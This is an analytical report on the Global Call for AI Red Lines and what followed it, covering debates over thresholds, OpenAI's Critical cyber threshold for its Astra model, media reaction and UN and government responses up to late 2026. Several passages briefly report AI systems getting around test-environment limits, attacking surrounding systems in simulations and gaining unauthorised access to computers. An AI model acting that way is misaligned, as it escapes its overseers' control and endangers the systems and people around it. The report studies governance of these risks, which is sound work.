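The list of signatories supports him on this point. Both PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the training of the most powerful models, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that trains advanced models, signed the call. They are very unlikely to want the same red lines.

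### Ségerie's reply

Ségerie replied that the call was only a first step. He had run a workshop that day to choose concrete lines, and he invited Habryka to propose some.

He also denied that the demand was generic. The signatories wanted an international agreement, hard prohibitions instead of voluntary tests, and enforcement by a set date, and they had listed the risks they meant. This is a good answer to part of the objection, because someone who only wants more transparency from AI companies, or a national law on hiring software, would not ask for an enforced international ban.

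#### Aviation and nuclear power

Ségerie addressed the missing thresholds by comparing AI to aviation and nuclear power. He argued that there is no obvious natural point at which a plane or reactor becomes unacceptably dangerous, but regulators still choose a limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. He thought the exact figure, which could have been ten times higher or lower, mattered less than having a limit, because a company that exceeds it has to act.

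The comparison is a reply to Habryka's point that no natural threshold exists. Speed limits have no natural threshold either, and a limit can be clear even if it is arbitrary.

But the regulators' number is useful because they also agree on what it measures. If 400 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, there would be about one such accident every 25 years. Regulators can debate whether that is tolerable because they have defined a serious accident. Any numerical threshold for AI would lack failure data, and the FAQ gives neither a number nor a definition of what to measure. The comparison therefore describes the work still to do without showing that it is possible.

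The companion article describes a more practical method, in which officials first agree on clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then narrow the grey area between them case by case. For self-replication, a program that copies itself inside a closed test environment might be acceptable, while one that copies itself onto strangers' computers would not be. Officials would then have something definite to discuss when they considered the harder cases in between.

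The article also raises a problem for the organisers' coalition. According to the article, developers must prove in advance that their systems will not cross a line, and for many current language models they "probably" cannot. If governments applied this strictly, many existing products would have to be redesigned. Some signatories would welcome that, but those who work for AI companies may not have realised that an article so closely linked to the call envisaged this outcome.

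#### Agreement before detail

Ségerie thought a technical body should work out the details and update them as the science changed. He later pointed out that governments first adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, then set specific controls in the Montreal Protocol and tightened them with expert advice. The EU likewise passed the AI Act before its officials had defined every test.

This is his strongest argument, because diplomats often agree on a principle first, and a text full of technical thresholds might not have reached anyone beyond AI specialists. But the ozone treaties dealt with one problem that had one main cause, while the call's signatories raised risks ranging from pandemics to unemployment. Negotiators would have to decide which of these to cover before they could set limits.

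The organisers have made some progress on which subjects the red lines should cover. They held six workshops in five countries and reported that the same six risks came up in each: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. They called the results independent, but participants could have read the call, which already mentions most of these dangers. The workshops are better evidence of agreement about which risks to worry about than about what to ban.

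The organisers also made their example on cyberattacks more specific. By mid-2026 it covered at least three cases: tools that let novices trick people out of their passwords on a mass scale, attacks on well-defended infrastructure that AI carries out entirely on its own, and the discovery and use of software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The second case comes closest to the bright line Habryka wanted. The third still requires someone to decide how much faster than defenders is unacceptable.

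#### What did the signatories endorse?

Ségerie thought the FAQ made clear what people were signing, but the organisers' own notes undermine this. The organisers say their examples are not endorsements, so a person could reject all ten and still sign in good conscience. By mid-2026 they also had a notice above the FAQ warning that the answers might not reflect every signatory's views.

Habryka's fear came partly true in July 2026, when Ségerie published a post urging readers to use the Hugging Face break-in to press for regulation. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, had "always been a clear red line", and that this was why the signatories had urged governments to act by the end of 2026. Some signatories surely had self-improvement in mind, but the text does not mention it, and others may have signed because of disinformation or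 unemployment. CeSIA could avoid this problem by asking signatories to endorse specific red lines separately and publishing who agreed.

### A treaty without inspectors

The organisers cited several older treaties to show that rivals can cooperate, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. A commenter on the launch post called the convention a poor example. It had no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union violated it with a large secret weapons programme.

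Ségerie said the team had known about this problem, which was why the signatories asked for verification and enforcement. He thought an agency able to inspect AI companies would already help tremendously, and said he would see whether he could add a caveat to the FAQ.

By mid-2026 the organisers had kept the biological convention in the FAQ without a caveat and added the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, a much better precedent because it has an inspectorate. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, which the organisers note was all of the declared stockpiles. Hidden weapons are harder to inspect, and a trained AI model is easier to hide than a warehouse of nerve gas because anyone with the file can copy it. The data centres where companies train the largest models are easier to find, so inspectors could probably do more by checking training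 than by tracing copies afterwards.

Enforcement matters for reasons beyond secrecy. Writing about red lines in general, David Manheim, another LessWrong contributor, objected to drawing more of them without enforcing them. He compared it to moving the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down the wall of a reservoir each time the water falls.

### A line somebody had already drawn

When Habryka asked for precision, Ségerie offered several stricter red lines. One would ban systems that a panel of experts judged to have a non-trivial chance of killing everyone. Two came from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. One of these, on cyberattacks, became a real test within a year.

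OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. "High" means a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" means it could open entirely new ones.

For cybersecurity, a model becomes Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

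This is far more precise than anything in the FAQ. It describes an ability that experts can test, and attaches a consequence to it.

#### Astra reaches the threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026).

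The evidence was strong. Experts had set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control. The definition requires "many" systems and the announcement describes two such targets in detail, so OpenAI still had to use its judgement, and it chose the more cautious reading.

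OpenAI recognised that the model had crossed the threshold and told the public, which is more than Habryka thought a line of this kind could achieve. The response that followed was less drastic than the word "halt" suggests.

| Activity | What OpenAI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training of models close to release | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, after the Hugging Face break-in | Continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
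| Internal work on Astra | Paused whatever did not meet the new security rules | Resumed in stages, with many tasks still on hold on 18 August |
| Largest planned training run | Held it back | Restarted it on 28 August |
| Astra's advanced cyber abilities | Limited them to a small group of testers | Planned wider access for defenders later |
| Astra's release | Delayed parts of it for several weeks | Went ahead in September with restrictions |

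The break-in explains part of the delay, because it prompted the two-week pause even though Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. The threshold alone might have had a smaller effect.

OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, and estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

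The large training run restarted four days before OpenAI formally declared Astra Critical. That did not necessarily break the promise, because the halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, and it believed it had done so by then. But OpenAI itself had defined the threshold, measured the model, written the safeguards and decided that they were good enough.

In OpenAI's published tests of attempts to get round the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI relied on further filters and account monitoring to catch the rest. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, the previous model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. The figures are encouraging, but OpenAI concluded only that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It did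 not publish a maximum acceptable risk of the kind that Ségerie admired in aviation.

Astra's release also shows how much a company's threshold can differ from a red line. The organisers define a red line as something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, whereas OpenAI's rule allows a Critical model once the company considers it safe enough. The release did not clearly violate the FAQ's example either, which covers the *uncontrolled* release of dangerous cyber agents, because OpenAI limited the most dangerous abilities to selected users.

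#### The conditions for starting again

In 2026 Ségerie became much more critical of OpenAI's rules. In *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, he attacked the other OpenAI line he had offered Habryka as an answer. One version of that line applies only after AI has progressed five times faster than in 2024 for several months. At that rate, seven months would bring almost three years of progress before anyone had to stop. He added that OpenAI had not defined how to measure the speed and that no outsider checked the result. He was now making the same complaint as Habryka.

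Ségerie also worried about how pauses end. In *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, he described a model that had got around the limits of its test environment earlier in 2026. OpenAI stopped using it internally, tested a new monitoring system on a small set of past incidents, and restored access within weeks, with no fixed standard for that decision. Later that year, he wrote that it was time to set out more clearly both the red lines and the conditions for lifting a pause.

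His replacement for the self-improvement threshold would halt development once an independent body determined that AI systems could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. METR already measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, and *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* calls for independent bodies to make that decision. This threshold would meet most of Habryka's demands, though the evaluators would first have to build enough two-month tasks to test whether systems had reached it.

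## How the press, companies and governments responded to the call

Habryka and Ségerie argued over the wording of the Global Call for AI Red Lines on a specialist forum, but most people who heard of the call probably heard of it from a news agency. Maria Ressa spoke on 22 September 2025, at the start of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, when presidents and prime ministers gather in New York and the world's press follows. *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that her address was about red lines.

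### Three hundred media mentions

The French news agency AFP and the US agency Associated Press (AP), whose reports are reprinted by newspapers around the world, covered the call. The Star in Malaysia and The Jakarta Post in Indonesia ran the same AFP story, under the titles *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* and *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines'* (2025).

Ségerie first counted 250 "mentions and articles in mass media" and later 300. On LessWrong he named AP, AFP, *Le Monde*, NBC, CNBC, *El País*, *The Hindu*, *The New York Times*, The Verge and the BBC, and in his CV he added *TIME*. Two of these 11 outlets, AFP and *Le Monde*, are French.

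He did not publish the full list or explain what he counted as a mention, so a mention could be an interview, a reprint or one paragraph in a story about something else. PBS's *Watch live day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025), for instance, carries an AP report on the UN's new AI bodies that mentions the call only partway through. Some signatories also publicised the call. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* is an announcement by a Nigerian organisation whose director had signed.

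A total of 300 is plausible for a story that both agencies carried, and anyone can look up the outlets Ségerie named. But many of the 300 were probably reprints. If, hypothetically, 40 outlets wrote their own articles and 260 reprinted an agency's, people in many countries would have seen the news, but only 40 newsrooms would have thought it worth a reporter's time.

Ségerie told Habryka that 300 mentions of Nobel laureates wanting global AI regulation were "already pretty good, even if the policy never gets realized". That is a reasonable view for someone trying to make a subject respectable, but it is a much lower standard than the call's, whose signatories wanted an enforced agreement within 15 months.

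### Praise, doubt and mockery

AFP explained what a red line was, listed some of the organisers' examples and quoted the call at length, but did not quote any critics. Fast Company's *Global leaders call for urgent AI regulations establishing red lines* (2025) was equally favourable and described the signatories as a "sweeping coalition".

Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, was more sceptical in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. It called the statement a meaningful step towards international consensus but thought it unlikely to change how governments regulate AI, "largely due to American opposition". It cited the Trump administration, which complained in its AI Action Plan that many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted Congress to "counter excessive foreign regulation".

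Gizmodo, a technology news site, made fun of the call with the headline *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. The joke was that the experts had found it too hard to say how governments should regulate AI, so they had asked for agreement on a few extreme cases and left governments to choose them.

Gizmodo made essentially the same complaint as Habryka, which the organisers could answer by writing better red lines. Transformer's complaint was harder to answer, because even perfectly drafted red lines would need the consent of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Gizmodo also raised this problem, noting that the United States had agreed under President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but wondering whether the Trump administration still held to that. It also cited reports that the administration's intelligence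 officials were annoyed with AI companies for refusing to allow domestic surveillance.

Some signatories also had reservations. Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for his doubts about language models, wrote in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the warning that AI could soon far surpass human abilities, and that he had a different view of what current models were doing. He signed because he thought people had done too little about the risks.

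### Company staff signed, but their chief executives did not

People at the three best-known American AI developers and at Microsoft supported the call. The table lists the most prominent of them, with their roles as given on the campaign's website.

| Company | Signatory | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Wojciech Zaremba | Co-founder |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist |
| Google DeepMind | Ian Goodfellow | Principal scientist |
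| Google | Peter Norvig | Director of engineering |
| Anthropic | Jason Clinton | Chief information security officer |
| Microsoft | Kate Crawford | Senior principal researcher |

When the Global Call for AI Red Lines launched, Transformer noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed it. In mid-2026, none of them was among the signatories displayed on the call's website.

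Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so fear of being associated with such warnings is unlikely to be why they didn't sign the 2025 call. The 2023 statement asked for no particular law, whereas the 2025 call asked for binding prohibitions by a fixed date. An employee who signs expresses a personal opinion, but governments and campaigners can hold a company to what its chief executive signs.

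The Chinese developer Z.ai is the only maker of leading models that signed the call as an organisation. American companies preferred to discuss limits among themselves, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At AI Safety Connect, where Ségerie and Niki Iliadis spoke on a panel about red lines, Chris Meserole described how the Forum works with its members to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk, mainly for biology and cybersecurity.

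In early 2026, Anthropic defended two limits that resemble the organisers' examples. According to the campaign's FAQ, the company's $200 million contract with the US Department of War barred the use of Anthropic's models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to drop either limit. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter urging their companies to uphold the same limits.

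The organisers counted this as a sign of progress, and it does show that some companies and many of their staff will hold to a red line even when it hurts them. But the customer who wanted the restrictions removed was the American government, whose agreement any treaty would need, so the episode also supports Transformer's pessimism.

### The Security Council debate of September 2025

Two days after Ressa's speech, the UN Security Council held a debate on AI. South Korea, which presided over the council that month, had proposed it in a letter dated 18 September, according to the UN transcript, so the debate was planned before the call was public. One of the speakers presented the call there.

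That speaker, Yoshua Bengio, told the council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would not harm people. According to Ségerie, he also said that 200 experts had come together that week "to support the development of international red lines". Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist who also briefed the council, instead prioritized smaller models that need less data, so that more countries could build their own.

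António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, demanded that people keep control of every use of force and every decision about nuclear weapons. He again called for a ban on weapons that kill without human control, and wanted a binding treaty by 2026.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said on behalf of the United States, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control." He listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations he said endanger progress.

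#### Did almost all members favour red lines?

Ségerie wrote of the debate that almost all council members were "in favor of AI regulation or setting red lines", and also that almost all countries were favourable to some red lines. The first claim is much weaker, because it would include a country that wants any kind of AI regulation.

The best public summary of the debate is the UN's press release, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, which is not an official record and gives most speakers only a sentence or two. The table sorts the 15 members by their main point in that summary. It also draws on the quotations Ségerie published and on Klare's (2025) account, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, in the journal of the Arms Control Association.

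| Main point | Council members |
|---|---|
| Prohibit or prevent weapons that kill without human control | China, France |
| Adopt international rules, or formal controls on military AI | Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| Guard against misuse or the dangers of AI in war | Denmark, Pakistan, Slovenia |
| Share the benefits of AI more fairly | Algeria, Guyana, Russia, Somalia |
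| Reject central international control | United States |

Seven members clearly wanted rules of some kind, or ten counting the three that stressed the dangers. Ségerie's first claim is therefore roughly right, though "most" would be safer than "almost all".

The second claim is harder to check. Only China and France can be shown to have named something they would prohibit, and both statements come from Ségerie's quotations. The UN's summary leaves them out, so it may well have left out similar statements by other members.

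The larger problem is that China and France both talked about autonomous weapons, which governments had been discussing at the UN for about a decade. Their statements agree with one of the organisers' examples, but do not show that either country would support a ban on AI that copies itself or on models that help people make biological weapons, which are closer to the reasons CeSIA started the campaign.

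Britain's speech was friendly but fell well short of endorsing a red line. Klare counted David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, among the speakers who called for formal controls on military AI. But in the British government's text, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025), the "only one way forward" is resilience, which Lammy explained as learning to use the tools and embedding them safely in society.

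Ségerie argued that the American position was less hostile than it sounded, because rejecting centralised governance is different from rejecting every international rule. He noted that Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. This would use AI to enforce an existing weapons ban without limiting AI itself. But the convention has never had inspectors, so an American offer to help check compliance was not trivial.

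CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes the main disagreement as between central governance and national frameworks. This disagreement matters more for the call than the general sympathy, because the call's signatories wanted an agreement with robust enforcement.

### Six workshops and no published list

The organisers had said the next step was to find the right red lines. They reported talks with diplomats from more than 20 countries and held their six workshops between October 2025 and spring 2026.

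The first was in New York. The second was in London at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, with 76 experts from 16 countries, and the third was in Singapore at AAAI, a large AI research conference. The others were in Delhi, during India's AI summit in February 2026, and in Paris, at UNESCO and then at the university Sciences Po.

The organisers planned, according to their FAQ, for governments at the Delhi summit to endorse some first red lines, based on the promises that companies had made in Seoul. In his CV, Ségerie reports that officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO attended his session on "unacceptable AI risks". Neither the CV nor the FAQ mentions the governments at the summit endorsing any red line, which the organisers would surely have publicised.

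The UNESCO workshop, part of a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also produced a preliminary result. Ségerie writes that the participants reached consensus on the "political bottlenecks" for red lines, meaning the obstacles to them.

#### The meeting with the laboratories

In March 2026 CeSIA and FAR.AI held a workshop in London with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. The participants compared the companies' risk thresholds and discussed how to make them consistent.

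This work is less glamorous than a speech at the UN but may be more useful. One company might withhold a model that can significantly help a chemistry graduate make a nerve agent, while another might withhold it only if it can guide someone with no training. The first company could then refuse to release a model that the second considers acceptable. A government turning company promises into law would first have to choose between the two definitions, and both companies would lobby for the looser one.

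Ségerie reports a comparison and a discussion, but no common threshold. The companies also had little reason to accept stricter limits than their rivals, which is why CeSIA wants a law.

#### What changed in the examples

The organisers have not published a list of red lines from the workshops, but the workshops probably widened the campaign. The clearest evidence is in the organisers' FAQ, where two examples added after the launch, on persuasion and on children, match two of the risks that they say came up at every workshop.

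A group in one of UNESCO's civil society networks is also refining possible red lines. In March 2026, the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention published a report that begins a list of ways AI could be misused for chemical weapons. The call's organisers suggested that other specialist bodies do the same. This makes sense because chemical weapons inspectors know better than AI researchers which step in making a weapon is the hardest.

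The organisers' account of their progress is less reliable about politicians. They write that since the launch, leaders including China's premier, Li Qiang, the American vice-president, JD Vance, and Pope Francis had voiced support for binding international guardrails. Francis died in April 2025, five months before the launch, so they may have meant his successor, Leo XIV. They do not quote Vance, and his support would be hard to reconcile with what Kratsios told the Security Council.

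### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN was setting up two AI bodies as the campaign began. One is a 40-member scientific panel that is to give governments independent assessments of AI's opportunities and risks. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of meetings open to all countries. The General Assembly launched it on 25 September 2025 and planned to continue it in 2026 and 2027.

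In her speech at the launch, Annalena Baerbock quoted Ressa on the importance of facts and trust (Baerbock, 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). She then named three challenges: a few companies and countries controlled AI, the rules were too slow, and the technology used too much energy. She did not mention red lines, although Ressa had asked for them at the UN that same week.

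In its report on the General Assembly, AP quoted Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a London think tank, who called the new bodies "a symbolic triumph" because they included so many countries, but expected them to be "mostly powerless" in practice.

The organisers of the call hoped that the panel would publish a brief on which red lines were technically clear and verifiable, and that the Dialogue's meeting in Geneva in July 2026 would produce a document summarising them. That document would have given diplomats an agreed, non-binding text to start from, which the campaign still lacked.

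By November 2026 Guterres was still asking countries to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He told the Security Council that the panel gave all countries the same evidence and the Dialogue gave each of them a voice. "We must use them to build effective cooperation," he said. His request suggests that governments had not agreed on a list of verifiable red lines in Geneva.

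### New promises in autumn 2026

The incidents of summer 2026, especially the break-in at Hugging Face, gave governments a stronger reason to act than the campaign had. Several initiatives followed within weeks, and some were close to what the signatories wanted.

On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called at the Human Rights Council for agreed international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He said a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI. Türk used the campaign's phrase, but he may not have taken it from the campaign, since scientists and others had used it before 2025.

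#### Twenty-two leaders

Two weeks later, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore.

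According to the Hindustan Times article *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the leaders wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring countries together when AI systems crossed defined capability thresholds.

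This is the closest governments have come to the 2025 call. Serving leaders signed it, whereas most of the politicians on the organisers' list had left office. Verification and thresholds were among CeSIA's main demands. Canada, Singapore and the EU had also sent officials to Ségerie's workshop in Delhi.

Unlike a red line, however, the statement would only have governments meet if a system crossed a threshold, and would not require anyone to stop anything. The leaders did not define the thresholds, and the statement is not binding. The signatories cited recent incidents as their reason, including systems that had evaded safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real computers. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. France's absence is awkward for CeSIA, whose main audience is the French government.

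#### Washington and Beijing

The campaign's FAQ mentions that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for AI guardrails at a summit in 2026. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026), their governments agreed in September to hold regular talks, which the American side called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". They also agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November.

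Neither arrangement, as announced, prohibits anything. But a channel for incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's AI agent broke into the other's power grid without orders. Regular talks are probably also a necessary first step towards a treaty on advanced AI, which would achieve little without both countries. The organisers deserve little of the credit, because the two governments had their own military and commercial reasons to talk.

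#### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee AI risks.

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord as focused mainly on self-regulation, and *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*, from the Romanian outlet Digi24, calls it a voluntary code of conduct. The accord contains no binding prohibitions, and a company that broke its promises would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

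The companies' promises resemble the 2024 Seoul commitments, which Ségerie had criticised for letting each company set its own thresholds. An external auditor is an improvement if it can publish its findings and has a fixed standard to judge by.

The accord also shows how far company leaders had shifted in a year. None of the three chief executives who stayed away from the 2025 call had wanted to endorse international limits. Digi24 reported that in September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all asked for slower development, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to continue at full speed. But even the accord that Amodei, Altman and Musk signed at home was voluntary, and they had asked for slower development, not a prohibition.

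### The end-2026 deadline

At the start of December 2026, a month before the call's deadline, governments had not reached an international agreement on AI red lines. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds countries that join, but it sets general human rights duties and does not regulate particular technologies. The organisers had described a four-step route to an agreement.

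| Step the organisers hoped for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments endorse first red lines in Delhi, February 2026 | The organisers report a workshop with officials but no endorsement |
| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on verifiable red lines | Guterres was still asking for common methods to evaluate and verify risks |
| The Geneva Dialogue summarises the red lines, July 2026 | Guterres was still asking for common baselines in November |
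| A UN resolution or a joint ministerial statement opens the way to treaty negotiations by the end of 2026 | 22 leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution, without opening negotiations |

The General Assembly could still pass a resolution in December, and France holds the G7 presidency until the end of that month. But even the last step would only have started the talks, so the enforced agreement that the signatories asked for will not exist by the end of the year.

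Progress on autonomous weapons, the most widely supported red line in the Security Council debate, was no better. In September 2025 Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026, but on 24 November 2026 he was still calling on countries to begin negotiating one. Governments had discussed this danger for years without starting negotiations, so the campaign's date was never realistic for newer dangers such as self-replication.

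#### A new date

The day before, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres had urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports his view that countries could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

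A "framework" can include much more than prohibitions, and countries could adopt one that bans nothing. The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, was mainly about money. In it, participants urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. They also wanted regional pools of specialised chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants supported an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

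Guterres's term ends at the end of the year, so he will not be in office to press for the framework after that. He told AFP that he would advise his successor to make sure AI is properly regulated.

In late November, Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that European officials were looking to a global AI deal after the American midterm elections, held earlier that month. He also reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The AI Act lets the Commission do this without a global deal, but only for models on the European market.

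#### The organisers' next steps

The organisers had not announced a new deadline of their own. In mid-2026 they listed the Geneva meeting, the General Assembly in September and the French G7 presidency as opportunities. CeSIA's job advertisement of May 2026 described an 18-month plan to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones, which implies a date of about November 2027, the same as Guterres's.

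They have prepared an argument for going ahead without the great powers. In their FAQ they cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017. Smaller states and campaigners brought about both treaties, although the largest military powers refused to join.

The Mine Ban Treaty changed what armies did because many of the countries that joined had mines to destroy. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty banning them, and that treaty has not removed any warheads. A red lines treaty without the United States and China would be more like the nuclear treaty, because most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries.

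AI companies want to sell to middle powers, which gives these countries an advantage with AI that they lack with warheads. The 21 countries whose leaders signed the September statement could jointly bar any model whose developer would not let independent inspectors test it. The largest companies might accept inspection to keep those customers, as many already comply with European rules. But a company that only wanted to use a dangerous model internally, such as to speed up its own research, would lose nothing by refusing.
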